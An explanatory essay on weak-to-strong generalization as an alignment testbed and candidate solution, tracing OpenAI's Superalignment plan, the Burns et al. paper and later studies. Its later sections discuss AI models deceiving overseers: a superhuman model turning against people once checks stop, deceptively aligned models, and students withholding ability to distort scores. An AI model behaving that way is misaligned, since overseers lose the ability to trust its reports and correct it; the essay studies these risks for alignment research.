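| Amazon reviews, unfamiliar | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| Medical exam questions, unfamiliar | 25.7% | 26.0% | 26.3% | 25.8% |

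Each method comes first at least once. On text, the methods are less than a point apart and the figures average only three runs, so the order may be chance. The image results average ten runs and show larger differences. The confidence loss beats bootstrapping on ImageNet but loses to it on all three unfamiliar datasets. The datasets differ in their images as well as in their familiarity, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. Either way, anyone using such a ranking for superhuman models has to decide which of today's tasks most resembles the future one.

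Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) test the testbed claim most directly, in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They first finetuned a strong model on a weak supervisor's written answers, then compared two ways of using the supervisor's preferences between pairs of answers. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), is a common method that trains the model to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model. The second, their own iterative label refinement, uses the preferences to revise the training data. The supervisor compares each written answer in the data with a new one from the strong model. If the supervisor prefers the new answer, it replaces the original, and the researchers retrain the base model on the revised data.

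With small models as supervisors, label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database programming and following instructions safely. DPO brought little or no improvement. The researchers then replaced the small models with human workers, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and between 30 seconds and a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again did better than DPO, this time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student.

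The ranking therefore stayed the same when humans replaced models as supervisors, as it should if the testbed is sound. Other results changed somewhat. DPO did improve the model with human supervisors, quickly at first when the researchers allowed it to make large changes, before its performance levelled off. Ye and colleagues found that the human results most resembled their simulations with poor written answers but reliable comparisons, probably because the workers could still tell which answer was better. The study tested human supervisors with only one pair of methods on one task, and the workers were short of time rather than ability. Ye and colleagues suggest repeating it with competition mathematics or harder programming problems, where people would make mistakes because the work is too difficult for them.

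## How the work was described, from 2023 to 2026

Ye and colleagues used the weak-to-strong setup as a testbed to compare two training methods. The setup came from a team that OpenAI had founded with a larger aim, to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The team's members presented their first paper both as progress toward a solution and as a way to study the problem. Most of what they wrote and said about the work includes both descriptions, in varying proportions.

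### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) and gave it four years to find out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It did not guarantee success and expected the team's research priorities to "evolve substantially".

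Leike explained the plan that month in AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would train a roughly human-level AI to do alignment research, rather than work out by itself how to align a superintelligence. That AI would first look for ways to align a somewhat more capable successor, which could then take the research further. Leike wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research so that the same people could produce hundreds of times as much of it. He expected the eventual solution for aligning superintelligence to look quite different from the techniques of 2023.

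The human researchers' part was therefore to align the first automated researcher well enough to trust it with the work. Leike thought scalable oversight was a natural next step after RLHF. Generalization was also among the interview's topics, but the idea of training strong models on weak labels came from Collin Burns. In a later post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike wrote that he probably wouldn't have thought of it himself, though the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing.

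The July statements are about a solution. They set a goal and a deadline but don't yet offer an experiment in which small models stand in for people.

### Two purposes in the first paper

In their December 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues introduce their weak-to-strong experiment as "a simple setup for studying the problem". They call the confidence loss and their other methods "proofs-of-concept" rather than "practical solutions we recommend deploying today".

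According to the same introduction, with much more progress people might use weak supervision to train superhuman reward models, or classifiers that recognize dangerous behaviour, and then use these to align superhuman systems. The warning against deployment therefore applies to the methods as they stood in 2023, and leaves open whether later versions could become part of a solution.

In their methodology section, Burns and colleagues say their setup removes "one of the main disanalogies in prior work". Most supervisors in earlier experiments were people who could still judge the models' output, unlike in the future problem. Burns and colleagues do not present the setup as a perfect analogy to that problem, and they name differences that remain.

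Each purpose has its own appendix. In Appendix F, Burns and colleagues discuss how to study a problem "that is not yet a problem". They warn that researchers could spend years on today's models, only for future models to develop new abilities that make the results useless. They recommend listing every assumption behind a result, varying the experiment to see whether the result holds, and continuing to revise the setup as researchers learn what future models look like.

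They choose methods the same way, concentrating on finetuning instead of prompting because they expect finetuning to keep working when a model knows things that no person has written down. They also warn that alignment researchers often prioritize what is useful today over what resembles the future problem. Most of this advice would apply to any alignment experiment, and it would still be sound if weak-to-strong training never aligned a model.

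Appendix G is about a solution. Burns and colleagues believe that weak-to-strong techniques "could serve as a key ingredient" in OpenAI's plan for aligning superintelligence. They adopt a plan that they credit to Leike and Sutskever, which has four steps:

1. Once a model is capable enough to automate alignment research, the team makes it a goal to align that model well enough to do this work safely.
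2. The team aligns the model with the most scalable techniques it has, such as RLHF, scalable oversight or weak-to-strong training.
3. It checks the result, for example by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by examining the model's internal workings.
4. The model then uses a large amount of computing power to work out how to align much smarter systems.

Weak-to-strong generalization belongs to the second step and is meant to ensure that this step "is solved". This is the paper's strongest description of it as a solution. The appendix also gives examples of what people might elicit from a superhuman model, such as whether a statement is true or whether a piece of code has a security hole. If the model's judgments were reliable enough, developers could turn them into a reward model and train other systems against it. If they were less reliable, people could still question the model by hand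 and use its answers to look for a better method. All of this depends on several assumptions, including that the base model is not already deceptive.

In their discussion section, Burns and colleagues ask what would convince them that they had a "solution" to superalignment, and say they don't have a complete answer. They expect to need setups that resemble the future problem more closely, better methods, and a scientific understanding of when and why the methods work. High scores on benchmarks would not be enough. On this view, a good testbed is necessary for a solution but not sufficient, so the two descriptions are compatible.

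### The announcement and the talks

OpenAI announced the paper the same day in a post on its website that opens more boldly than the paper. In the post's first paragraph, Burns and colleagues write that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4’s capabilities", with performance close to the level of GPT-3.5. They do not say there that this result comes from the language tasks alone. In the paper's abstract, they include this limit and add that the result depended on the confidence loss.

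The claim is weaker in the announcement's results section, where "most" of GPT-4's capabilities becomes "much" and the claim is limited to language tasks. The next paragraph describes the method as a proof of concept that still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data. The opening omits this failure, which matters more than the success on language tasks when judging the method as a solution.

The announcement also describes in two ways how close the work comes to the real problem. The opening says the new research direction lets the team "directly tackle" a central challenge of aligning superhuman models. The caption to the main illustration says that nobody can directly study the problem today, and that the team is studying a simple analogy instead. The two are consistent if "tackle" means making progress through the analogy, but the opening suggests a solution and the caption suggests a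 testbed.

OpenAI also released its code and offered $10 million in grants for work on superhuman alignment, with a particular interest in weak-to-strong generalization.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the paper's authors, reused the opening paragraph on his website. He calls the results promising and initial and links to the paper and OpenAI's post, but he doesn't mention the preference data. He embeds a message he posted that day, in which he asks whether weak supervision can "summon" a strong model's knowledge of whether it is acting safely. He lists the paper there as an oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024, so the opening paragraph was still on the page several months later.

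Burns had previewed the work to an audience of machine learning researchers earlier in the week of the release. He introduced it as "a new research direction for solving alignment". He said that if GPT-2 could align GPT-4 as well as people do today, with no human involved, he would consider it a huge milestone, but alignment would still be unsolved. He said the confidence loss was not meant to be the main contribution, since it only showed that simple changes could greatly improve generalization. He also said the team did not yet know how to get good results with reward models, which were arguably more important than the language tasks.

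Burns spent much of the talk inviting researchers to use the setup. He said the experiments needed little computing power and were easy to start, and that researchers could contribute without a background in alignment. They didn't even have to care about alignment, he said, because whether a student can outperform its teacher is an interesting question in itself. He ended by calling the work one of the most promising directions for actually aligning superhuman models.

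Burns and Pavel Izmailov presented the work again, this time to the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts and developers, which posted the recording on 26 February 2024. Burns recalled that OpenAI's alignment researchers had helped develop RLHF in 2017, and that within a few years it had gone from a research idea to an essential part of the company's products. "Our goal is to repeat that story", he said. Neither the paper nor the announcement had made this comparison, which implies that the work will lead to a technique developers use on real systems.

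In the same talk, Burns called the setup a "basic framework" for scientific questions, such as whether mistakes in 1% of human labels would matter much and why some abilities are harder to elicit than others. Izmailov described the experiments as a "toyish" version of what they hoped to do with superhuman models.

One listener had understood the method as aligning a weak model and then using it to align a stronger one. Burns replied that he usually thought of people as the weak supervisor in the future case. A weak model could do the job, but he guessed that people would do it better. The small model is therefore part of the experiment but need not be part of the eventual method. Burns left open what people would supervise. They might train a model to say whether a statement is true, whether a response follows instructions, or whether an action is safe, and he wanted experiments to show which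 of these an alignment scheme should build on.

### Leike's reservations

Leike's post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, is undated, but he wrote it while the paper was still the team's latest. He writes little about the setup and a great deal about how to use the technique. He says that either scalable oversight or weak-to-strong training could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. If scalable oversight failed and weak-to-strong training worked very well, OpenAI could align its superhuman models using only weak-to-strong training. In practice, Leike expected to combine them. For instance, people could judge debates between AI systems, and the developers could train their strongest model to extend those judgments to new debates.

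Leike was less comfortable with the "leap of faith" that people would take on tasks nobody can check, and wrote that he personally was "not a fan" of it. Tests on other tasks might give some reassurance, and very expensive evaluations might cover a few cases. But a superhuman model should be able to tell when people had stopped checking, and Leike thought this would be a natural moment for it to turn against them.

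He therefore preferred to use weak-to-strong training alongside other safeguards. Developers could use it to check a model trained with scalable oversight, and could also ask the model the same question in several ways or compare its answers with its internal workings. A dishonest model would have to stay consistent across all of these checks, and each new one would make that harder. Here the technique is one part of a solution that doesn't rely on it alone.

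Leike also roughly estimated how much weak-to-strong generalization might contribute, measuring the distance between models in orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute. The team's techniques were meant for models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level. Naive weak-to-strong training might cover one of these. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced, which might cover one or two more, and scalable oversight or other methods would have to cover the rest. He put superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level, and left the distance beyond the first four to the automated researchers.

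Leike warned that these numbers were educated guesses with large margins of error. His estimates imply that the technique would cover perhaps a quarter of the distance to the first target, which was well short of superintelligence.

### The conference version

The ICML version has the same experiments and main results, but Burns and colleagues changed several statements about what the work is for. Some of the changes emphasize the testbed. In 2023, they concluded that it was easier than ever to make progress on aligning superhuman models. In the ICML conclusion, they wrote that the work provides "a framework" for studying a key aspect of the problem, along with proof-of-concept methods.

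The plan for alignment also became more tentative. The plan adopted from Leike and Sutskever became "one possible high level plan", and "we will align this model" became an instruction that didn't specify who would carry it out. A new warning described the appendices on methodology and on the plan as much more speculative than the rest of the paper. The word "superalignment" disappeared from most of the text, although the team's name remained on the first page.

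Other changes went the opposite way. The introduction no longer warns against deploying the methods, although the main text still describes them as proofs of concept. Burns and colleagues also cut two statements that had supported the idea of a testbed: that their setup removes one of the main disanalogies in earlier work, and that researchers could use it to compare scalable oversight with methods based on generalization.

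The new version keeps the strongest claims about a solution. It still describes weak-to-strong techniques as a possible "key ingredient", and the goal is still to ensure that the second step of the plan is solved. It softens one statement about RLHF but still says that naive human-level supervision "will be insufficient" to align superhuman models.

Burns and colleagues don't explain these changes. They may have made the cuts because a conference paper has to be shorter. ICML's reviewers are also not supposed to know who wrote a submission, so the team could not easily call OpenAI's plan its own. This would also explain why "our internal ChatGPT reward modeling dataset" became "the ChatGPT reward modeling dataset". Length and anonymity don't explain the new conclusion or the warning about speculation. The reviewers, whom the team thanks for their comments, may have asked for those, or the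 team may have become more cautious.

### After the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the middle of May 2024, and Wired reported on 17 May that the company had disbanded the team and would divide its work among other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to products at OpenAI. He did not blame the results of the weak-to-strong experiments, so the end of the team is poor evidence that its members had given up on the technique. It did end the four-year plan in the form OpenAI had announced.

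Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic to continue what he called the superalignment mission. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. These are the main elements of the plan he had described at OpenAI. Weak-to-strong generalization appears here as a research area that should help solve the superalignment problem.

In January 2025, Anthropic still included weak-to-strong generalization in a list of technical research directions that it recommended to others in AI safety, placing it under scalable oversight in the broad sense of that term. In 2026, Anthropic used the weak-to-strong setup to test how well automated researchers could do alignment research. The automated researchers worked on weak-to-strong training, and the setup provided a score for their work. In OpenAI's plan, by contrast, weak-to-strong training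 was one of the techniques that might align an automated researcher.

In order of date, these are the claims that the authors and their institutions made:

| Date | Statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment plan and Leike's interview | Solution: align an automated researcher, which then solves the rest |
| December 2023 | Burns's preview talk | Both: a direction for solving alignment and an easy setup to experiment with |
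| December 2023 | First version of the paper | Both: a setup for study and a possible "key ingredient" of the plan |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | Both, with the solution more prominent in the opening |
| December 2023 | Aschenbrenner's announcement | Both, in the words of OpenAI's opening |
| Undated, soon after the paper | Leike's post | Solution, preferably combined with other methods |
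| February 2024 | Burns and Izmailov's talk | Both: a successor to RLHF and a framework for science |
| May 2024 | Leike on his work at Anthropic | Solution: one of three research areas |
| July 2024 | Conference version of the paper | Both, with the testbed more prominent in the conclusion |
| January 2025 | Anthropic's recommended directions | Solution: one approach to scalable oversight |
| 2026 | Anthropic's test of automated researchers | Testbed |

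The emphasis did not shift steadily from solution to testbed. The paper and OpenAI's announcement, released on the same day, differ more in emphasis than the two versions of the paper do. Burns made the comparison with RLHF two months after the paper came out, when the failure on preference data was already public. Within OpenAI, the clearest shift toward describing the work as a testbed is in the conference version, but it is modest and may be partly due to the format.

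Anthropic's statements also leave open whether weak-to-strong generalization is a solution to superalignment or a testbed for studying it. In 2024 and 2025, Leike and Anthropic listed it among research that should help align future systems, and in 2026 they used the setup to test automated researchers. The two descriptions also concern different things, a research area and an experiment.

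## How far the models resemble humans and superhuman systems

Weak-to-strong training depends on the same analogy whether people use it to align superhuman AI or to compare methods. A GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 has to resemble a person supervising a superhuman model. The argument that results will carry over has two premises:

1. The small model's mistakes affect the large model's training much as human mistakes would affect a superhuman model's.
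2. The large model's knowledge is about as hard to bring out as a superhuman model's would be.

If both are true, and the superhuman model is not deceiving its supervisors, a method that works in the experiment has a fair chance of working in the future case. Burns and colleagues have doubts about both premises. They expect a superhuman model to copy people more readily than GPT-4 copies a small model, a difference they call imitation saliency. They also suspect that GPT-4's abilities were artificially easy to bring out because its pretraining text showed people doing similar tasks, which they call pretraining leakage. Either difference would make today's results look better than future ones.

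### Copying the supervisor

A superhuman model trained on human text would probably be very good at predicting what people say. If it were then trained on labels written by people, it could match all of them, including the wrong ones, by predicting what a person would say, whereas giving the correct answer would match only the labels that people got right.

GPT-4 was trained to predict human writing and has had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of small language models. This may be why larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. If the supervisor were a person, larger students might copy more mistakes than smaller ones.

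The number of mistakes in the labels is a poor predictor of how many a student will copy. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and changed some of them until the error rate matched a weak model's. In different versions, they changed labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, on the questions the ceiling model was least sure of, or on those it answered correctly with the most confidence. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between versions, even though the labels were equally accurate.

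Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors, presumably because length is easy to detect. With random errors there was no pattern to learn, and accuracy often kept rising throughout training.

The researchers also mixed the two kinds of error. They trained a simple classifier as the supervisor, using only 300 features of a model's internal representation, then changed some of its labels at random. The student classifier could use all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's own mistakes exactly, but it could not predict the random changes. It ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random changes, which means it filtered out the noise but kept the supervisor's mistakes.

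Human labels probably contain both random and systematic errors. A tired rater sometimes clicks the wrong button, and many raters may share a false belief. More labels would help the student model learn despite the misclicks, but they wouldn't correct the shared belief.

In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into the question. Each prompt ended with a remark such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", where "correct" or "incorrect" was the weak label. The student only had to repeat that word to fit its training labels. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

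The confidence loss may have failed here because the student still learns mainly from the weak labels at first. If the student has already learned to imitate its supervisor by the time the loss gives much weight to its own answers, the loss reinforces the imitation.

This test is probably harsher than the future case will be. People would not write their answers into the questions, so a superhuman model would have to predict those answers and would sometimes be wrong. Still, the result counts against the confidence loss as a candidate solution, because nearly all of its benefit depended on the student being poor at imitation.

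The result's implications are less clear for the testbed, which only has to rank methods correctly. The confidence loss was still ahead on average and worked to some extent on several tasks. But its reported average was 0.046 ± 0.108, so the lead is small compared with the uncertainty.

### What theory says about disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that makes the role of imitation precise. It concerns tasks where a model predicts a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. The distance between two sets of predictions is the average squared difference between them. Writing w for the weak teacher, s for the student after training, and t for the truth, the result is:

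d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, which is Charikar and colleagues' term for the distance between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is 6 or less.

The result holds under these conditions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This is true when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network.
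- The correct function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that best fits the teacher's labels over all possible inputs. The teacher itself can be outside the set.

The proof treats each function as a point and the functions the student can learn as a convex region. The correct function is inside the region and the teacher is usually outside it. Training puts the student at the point in the region nearest to the teacher. From there, the directions to the teacher and to the correct function form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct function is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which is the inequality above.

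The student improves on its teacher because it can't reproduce everything the teacher does. If it could, it would match the teacher exactly, so the misfit would be zero and the student would gain nothing. A superhuman model that could represent its human supervisors' mistakes would also gain nothing, at least if it were trained until it fit their labels as well as possible.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version, with extra error terms, for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels. In their experiments on artificial data and three datasets of molecular properties, the student's gain was close to the misfit. On one of these datasets, they trained students on labels from eight different weak models. The best student was the one with the lowest value for the teacher's error minus the misfit. All eight students had larger errors than the strict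 formula allows (1.07 rather than 0.90 for the best one), which the extra error terms can account for.

Misfit can be calculated without correct answers, so people could compare a superhuman model's answers with their own labels and treat the disagreement as a sign of improvement. Charikar and colleagues showed the risk of this in another experiment, where they swapped the two models so that the better one taught the worse one. The misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost. The same thing happened when they left the models in place but gave them too little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. Disagreement indicates improvement only if the student understands the task better than the supervisor, and the supervisor needs other evidence to know that.

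*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to classification, the kind of task OpenAI mostly used. It measures error by cross-entropy and misfit by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

A second line of theory is more pessimistic about naive finetuning. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) studies a strong model that already has the skill people want but applies it in the wrong way. The weak labels show the right way, but with random errors. Finetuning pulls the strong model toward each label and penalizes it for moving away from its original answers. No penalty setting works well, because the model learns the labels' errors if the penalty is small and keeps its old behaviour if the penalty is large.

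One of their examples is teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, with the much weaker model Falcon-7B as the supervisor. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After finetuning on answers like this, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but did worse on an easy request. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it offered to come up with some but didn't give any.

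As an alternative, the researchers put some of the weak answers into GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and had it answer the training questions again. It then named Paul Newman, still in pirate style. In their mathematical model, finetuning on these new answers avoids the problem, although they found in a 2025 paper on refinement methods that relabelling can leave some error too.

Charikar et al. and Somerstep et al. reach different conclusions mainly because their students differ in what they can copy. In Charikar et al.'s inequality, the student has to fit all the labels with one function from a restricted set, so it can't copy every mistake. In Somerstep et al.'s pirate model, the student adjusts its answer to each question separately, and only the penalty stops it from fitting every error. A superhuman model that understands human behaviour well could be more like the second student, although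 human errors, unlike those in the pirate model, would follow patterns.

### Human mistakes and model mistakes

We can't predict from theory which mistakes people will make or how easily a superhuman model will learn them. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from comparing language models with one another.

Different language models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

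In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If several weak models supervised a stronger one together, their shared mistakes would remain in the labels in the same way.

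OpenAI's supervisors and students had the same general architecture and pretraining data, so their mistakes probably overlapped a good deal, which may have reduced the gains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. It measured how similar the supervisor's and student's mistakes were before weak-to-strong training, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. Students gained less where the mistakes were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, and controlling for it weakened the correlation to −0.35.

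A person's mistakes may overlap less with the student's than a small model's do. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks language models' responses resemble each other much more than people's do. A student might therefore learn more from a person than from a small model of its own family. The analogy could then be too pessimistic, because human labels would contain fewer of the mistakes the student was going to make anyway. It could also be too optimistic, because the student might more easily learn the mistakes they did contain.

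These studies show how much models resemble each other but don't compare their mistakes with people's on the same questions. Burns and colleagues roughly compared which questions are difficult for models and for people. They had GPT-4 judge which question was easier in many pairs, then used the results to rank the questions by difficulty. They compared this ranking with human difficulty ratings, where these existed, and with small models' confidence. The measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as mathematics than on some language tasks. For example, GPT-4 tended to rank long questions as harder, although they may be easier for a small model because they provide more context. A small model may therefore be a better substitute for a person on mathematics than on the language tasks where OpenAI had its best results.

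Experiments with human supervisors provide more direct evidence. Ye and colleagues' results with human workers resembled those from one of their simulations, so small models could imitate these workers fairly well once the researchers matched both the kind and amount of error. But the workers were only short of time, and people who can't understand the work at all may make other mistakes.

More worryingly, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made models more convincing but no more accurate. People's errors must have followed some pattern that training could exploit. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever people approve of, so it may find such patterns more easily than a short finetuning run on fixed labels.

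Sandwiching is another kind of experiment, in which non-experts use a model that knows more than they do and researchers judge the results using experts or known answers. *Weak-to-Strong (W2S)*, a textbook chapter, describes one in which people used a chatbot to help them answer exam questions and questions about short stories. They scored substantially higher than either people or the chatbot alone. This shows that less knowledgeable people can get better answers with a model than it gives alone, but nobody trained the model on their answers, so the experiment doesn't test imitation.

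*Great Models Think Alike* cites a more hopeful case from chess, in which models trained on human games came to play better than the people they learned from. This may be because different players make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in training, as random errors do. Errors in human judgments of a superhuman model's work may cancel out less if most people are fooled in the same way.

### Knowledge in the pretraining text

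Even if small models were perfect substitutes for people, GPT-4 might be a poor substitute for a superhuman model. Its pretraining data very probably included simple science questions like those in the SciQ dataset, often with answers that people had written. If so, weak labels only have to bring out something that people had already demonstrated in that data.

A superhuman model's most useful knowledge may not appear in any text. For example, it might learn through reinforcement learning to write enormous programs and to recognize dangerous ones, without having read a correct human judgment about such programs. Burns and colleagues call this knowledge latent and expect it to be harder to elicit than knowledge that appears in text.

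Critics have concluded from the prompting results that leakage may explain much of the effect. If five examples in a prompt often work about as well as finetuning, the largest models can already do the task, and thousands of weak labels may do little more than specify which task to do.

There is something to this, but the labels did matter. Prompts with five weak labels worked worse than prompts with five correct ones, and better supervisors produced better results. The experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also give the student's accuracy before it saw any weak labels. These are the averages over all 12 pairs and 15 tasks:

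| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Strong model before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The strong model had most of its final accuracy before training, as the critics would expect. But it started out less accurate than its supervisor, and training on the weak labels raised its accuracy by 7.4 points, about two thirds of the gain from correct labels.

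The same researchers think that the supervisors taught their students things that only the supervisors knew. When the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those correct answers may be due to chance, since the tasks have only two possible answers and two training runs of the same model can easily differ on borderline questions. When the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on correct labels was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. This figure matters more for the idea of elicitation, because the student could not have learned those answers from its supervisor.

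On chess puzzles, some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. The pretraining data included games in the same notation as the puzzles, which probably made the model's chess ability easy to use from the start. Human labels could similarly hide abilities that a superhuman model can already use easily.

### AlexNet and DINO

Burns and colleagues answer the concern about leakage with an image experiment. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which learn from unlabeled images and so never saw a classification task in pretraining. They also can't be prompted for an answer.

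AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories by what the pictures show. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of their internal representations. They tested the result on 10,000 other photographs:

| Student | Supervisor | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO with a ResNet-50 network | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
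| DINO with a ViT-B/8 network | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students did clearly better than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a model to have been trained on the answers beforehand, and leakage doesn't explain the whole effect.

The experiment doesn't settle how hard superhuman knowledge would be to elicit. Photographs in the same category often look alike, so a model can learn much about how the categories differ from the images alone. Whether a program is safe or an answer is honest may not be apparent in the same way. The better DINO model also recovered a smaller share of its gap than the other one did, and it stayed more than ten points below its ceiling. The student is a linear classifier on fixed representations, which limits how much of AlexNet's behaviour it can copy. The experiment therefore removes leakage but keeps a condition that makes imitation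 difficult.

Yao's experiments with checkpoints don't settle the matter either, because students may have needed long pretraining to develop a general understanding of the tasks, or just to see enough similar text.

### Elicitation without a supervisor

If the strong model already has the knowledge, it may be possible to bring it out with no supervisor at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model creates its own training labels. The large-scale version works as follows:

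1. The pretrained model labels a set of unlabelled examples, and the algorithm corrects labels that contradict each other.
2. The algorithm divides the examples into several parts and keeps related examples together.
3. For each part, it trains the model on the labels of all the other parts, and the trained model then relabels the part it did not see. The algorithm again corrects contradictions.
4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.

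The method looks for a consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another. Burns and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023, when they listed consistency among the properties that a good generalization should have and that researchers could check without knowing the correct answers.

The confidence loss already partly does this, since the largest students' own answers made up three quarters of their training target. PGR can't show how much the supervisor contributed, because none of the three scores in the formula comes from a model trained only on its own labels.

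Researchers could add that score as a fourth. If a student trained on its own labels did as well as one trained on weak labels, a high PGR on that task would show that the knowledge was easy to elicit. It would be little evidence that weak supervision works, so the task would be a poor choice for testing supervision methods. Tasks where self-labelling fails and weak labels help would be more useful, because a person supervising a superhuman model would have something to contribute there.

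Removing the supervisor would remove the supervisor's mistakes but not fully remove the risk of imitation. A model that had learned from human text could label every example with what people would say. Those labels might be as consistent with one another as the correct ones, in which case checking for contradictions would not reveal which set the model had produced.

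## The assumptions of honest models and limited optimization

Weak-to-strong training could fail to align a superhuman model even if small models were good substitutes for people and GPT-4 were a good substitute for the superhuman model. In Appendix G.3 of their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues list six further assumptions behind a plan that relies on it:

- Base models are not deceptive.
- The concepts that people elicit can withstand heavy optimization, or the plan doesn't need them to.
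- The concepts people care about, such as honesty, are natural to the superhuman model.
- AI passes through a moderately superhuman stage slowly enough for people to make use of it.
- A moderately superhuman model, perhaps four orders of magnitude of compute beyond its supervisors, is enough to solve alignment.
- Developers can align that model without first answering hard questions about human values.

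Burns and colleagues don't think these assumptions necessarily hold by default. They want researchers to test the assumptions, work to make them true, or reduce the harm if they are false.

### What the experiment can test

The plan assumes that somewhat superhuman models will exist long enough to finish the alignment research before AI improves itself recursively or causes a catastrophe. It also assumes that an automated researcher can avoid disaster while people still disagree about values. Experiments in which one model labels data for another cannot test either assumption. If either is false, the plan is in trouble, but the experiments compare training methods just as well.

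The experiment provides more evidence about the four orders of magnitude, or ten thousand times as much effective pretraining compute. The 2023 models spanned seven orders, so researchers can measure how well a method works across a gap of four, but not how far beyond people the first useful automated researcher will be. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike gives a reason to expect a larger gap. Models have uneven skills. GPT-4, for example, would beat anyone at trivia but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperformed human researchers at every relevant task would probably be far ahead of them at many, and might well be more than four orders beyond human level.

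Researchers can also test part of the assumption about natural concepts by checking whether weak labels bring out a concept such as truth on questions with known answers. But the assumption also requires the model to extend the concept to new cases as people would if they understood everything the model understands, and nobody knows the answers in those cases. If the model has no such concept, weak labels have nothing suitable to bring out, and the candidate solution fails. The testbed would also be less useful, because today's tasks would then differ from future ones in the most important respect.

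### Students that withhold their ability

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves a goal its developers did not intend. Burns and colleagues start from base models to avoid this problem. They expect pretraining to produce models that are highly intelligent but not highly agentic, with no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive. Developers would first elicit this safe model's abilities, then use them to build an aligned system, which could be agentic.

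They also expect that some superhuman knowledge may come from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, which is in some tension with this reasoning. A model that learned that way would no longer be a plain base model, and might have acquired goals along with the knowledge.

Extrapolating from today's performance gap recovered (PGR) to a superhuman model requires assuming that the scores reflect what the model can do. A model that withheld its ability could distort both the student's score and the ceiling, which is the same model's score after finetuning on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72%, and the ceiling is 75%, although the model could have reached 90%. The PGR is 12/15, or 0.8, but measured against the model's real ability it would be 12/30, or 0.4.

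Even a student with a PGR of 1 might behave differently once nobody could check its work, as Leike warned.

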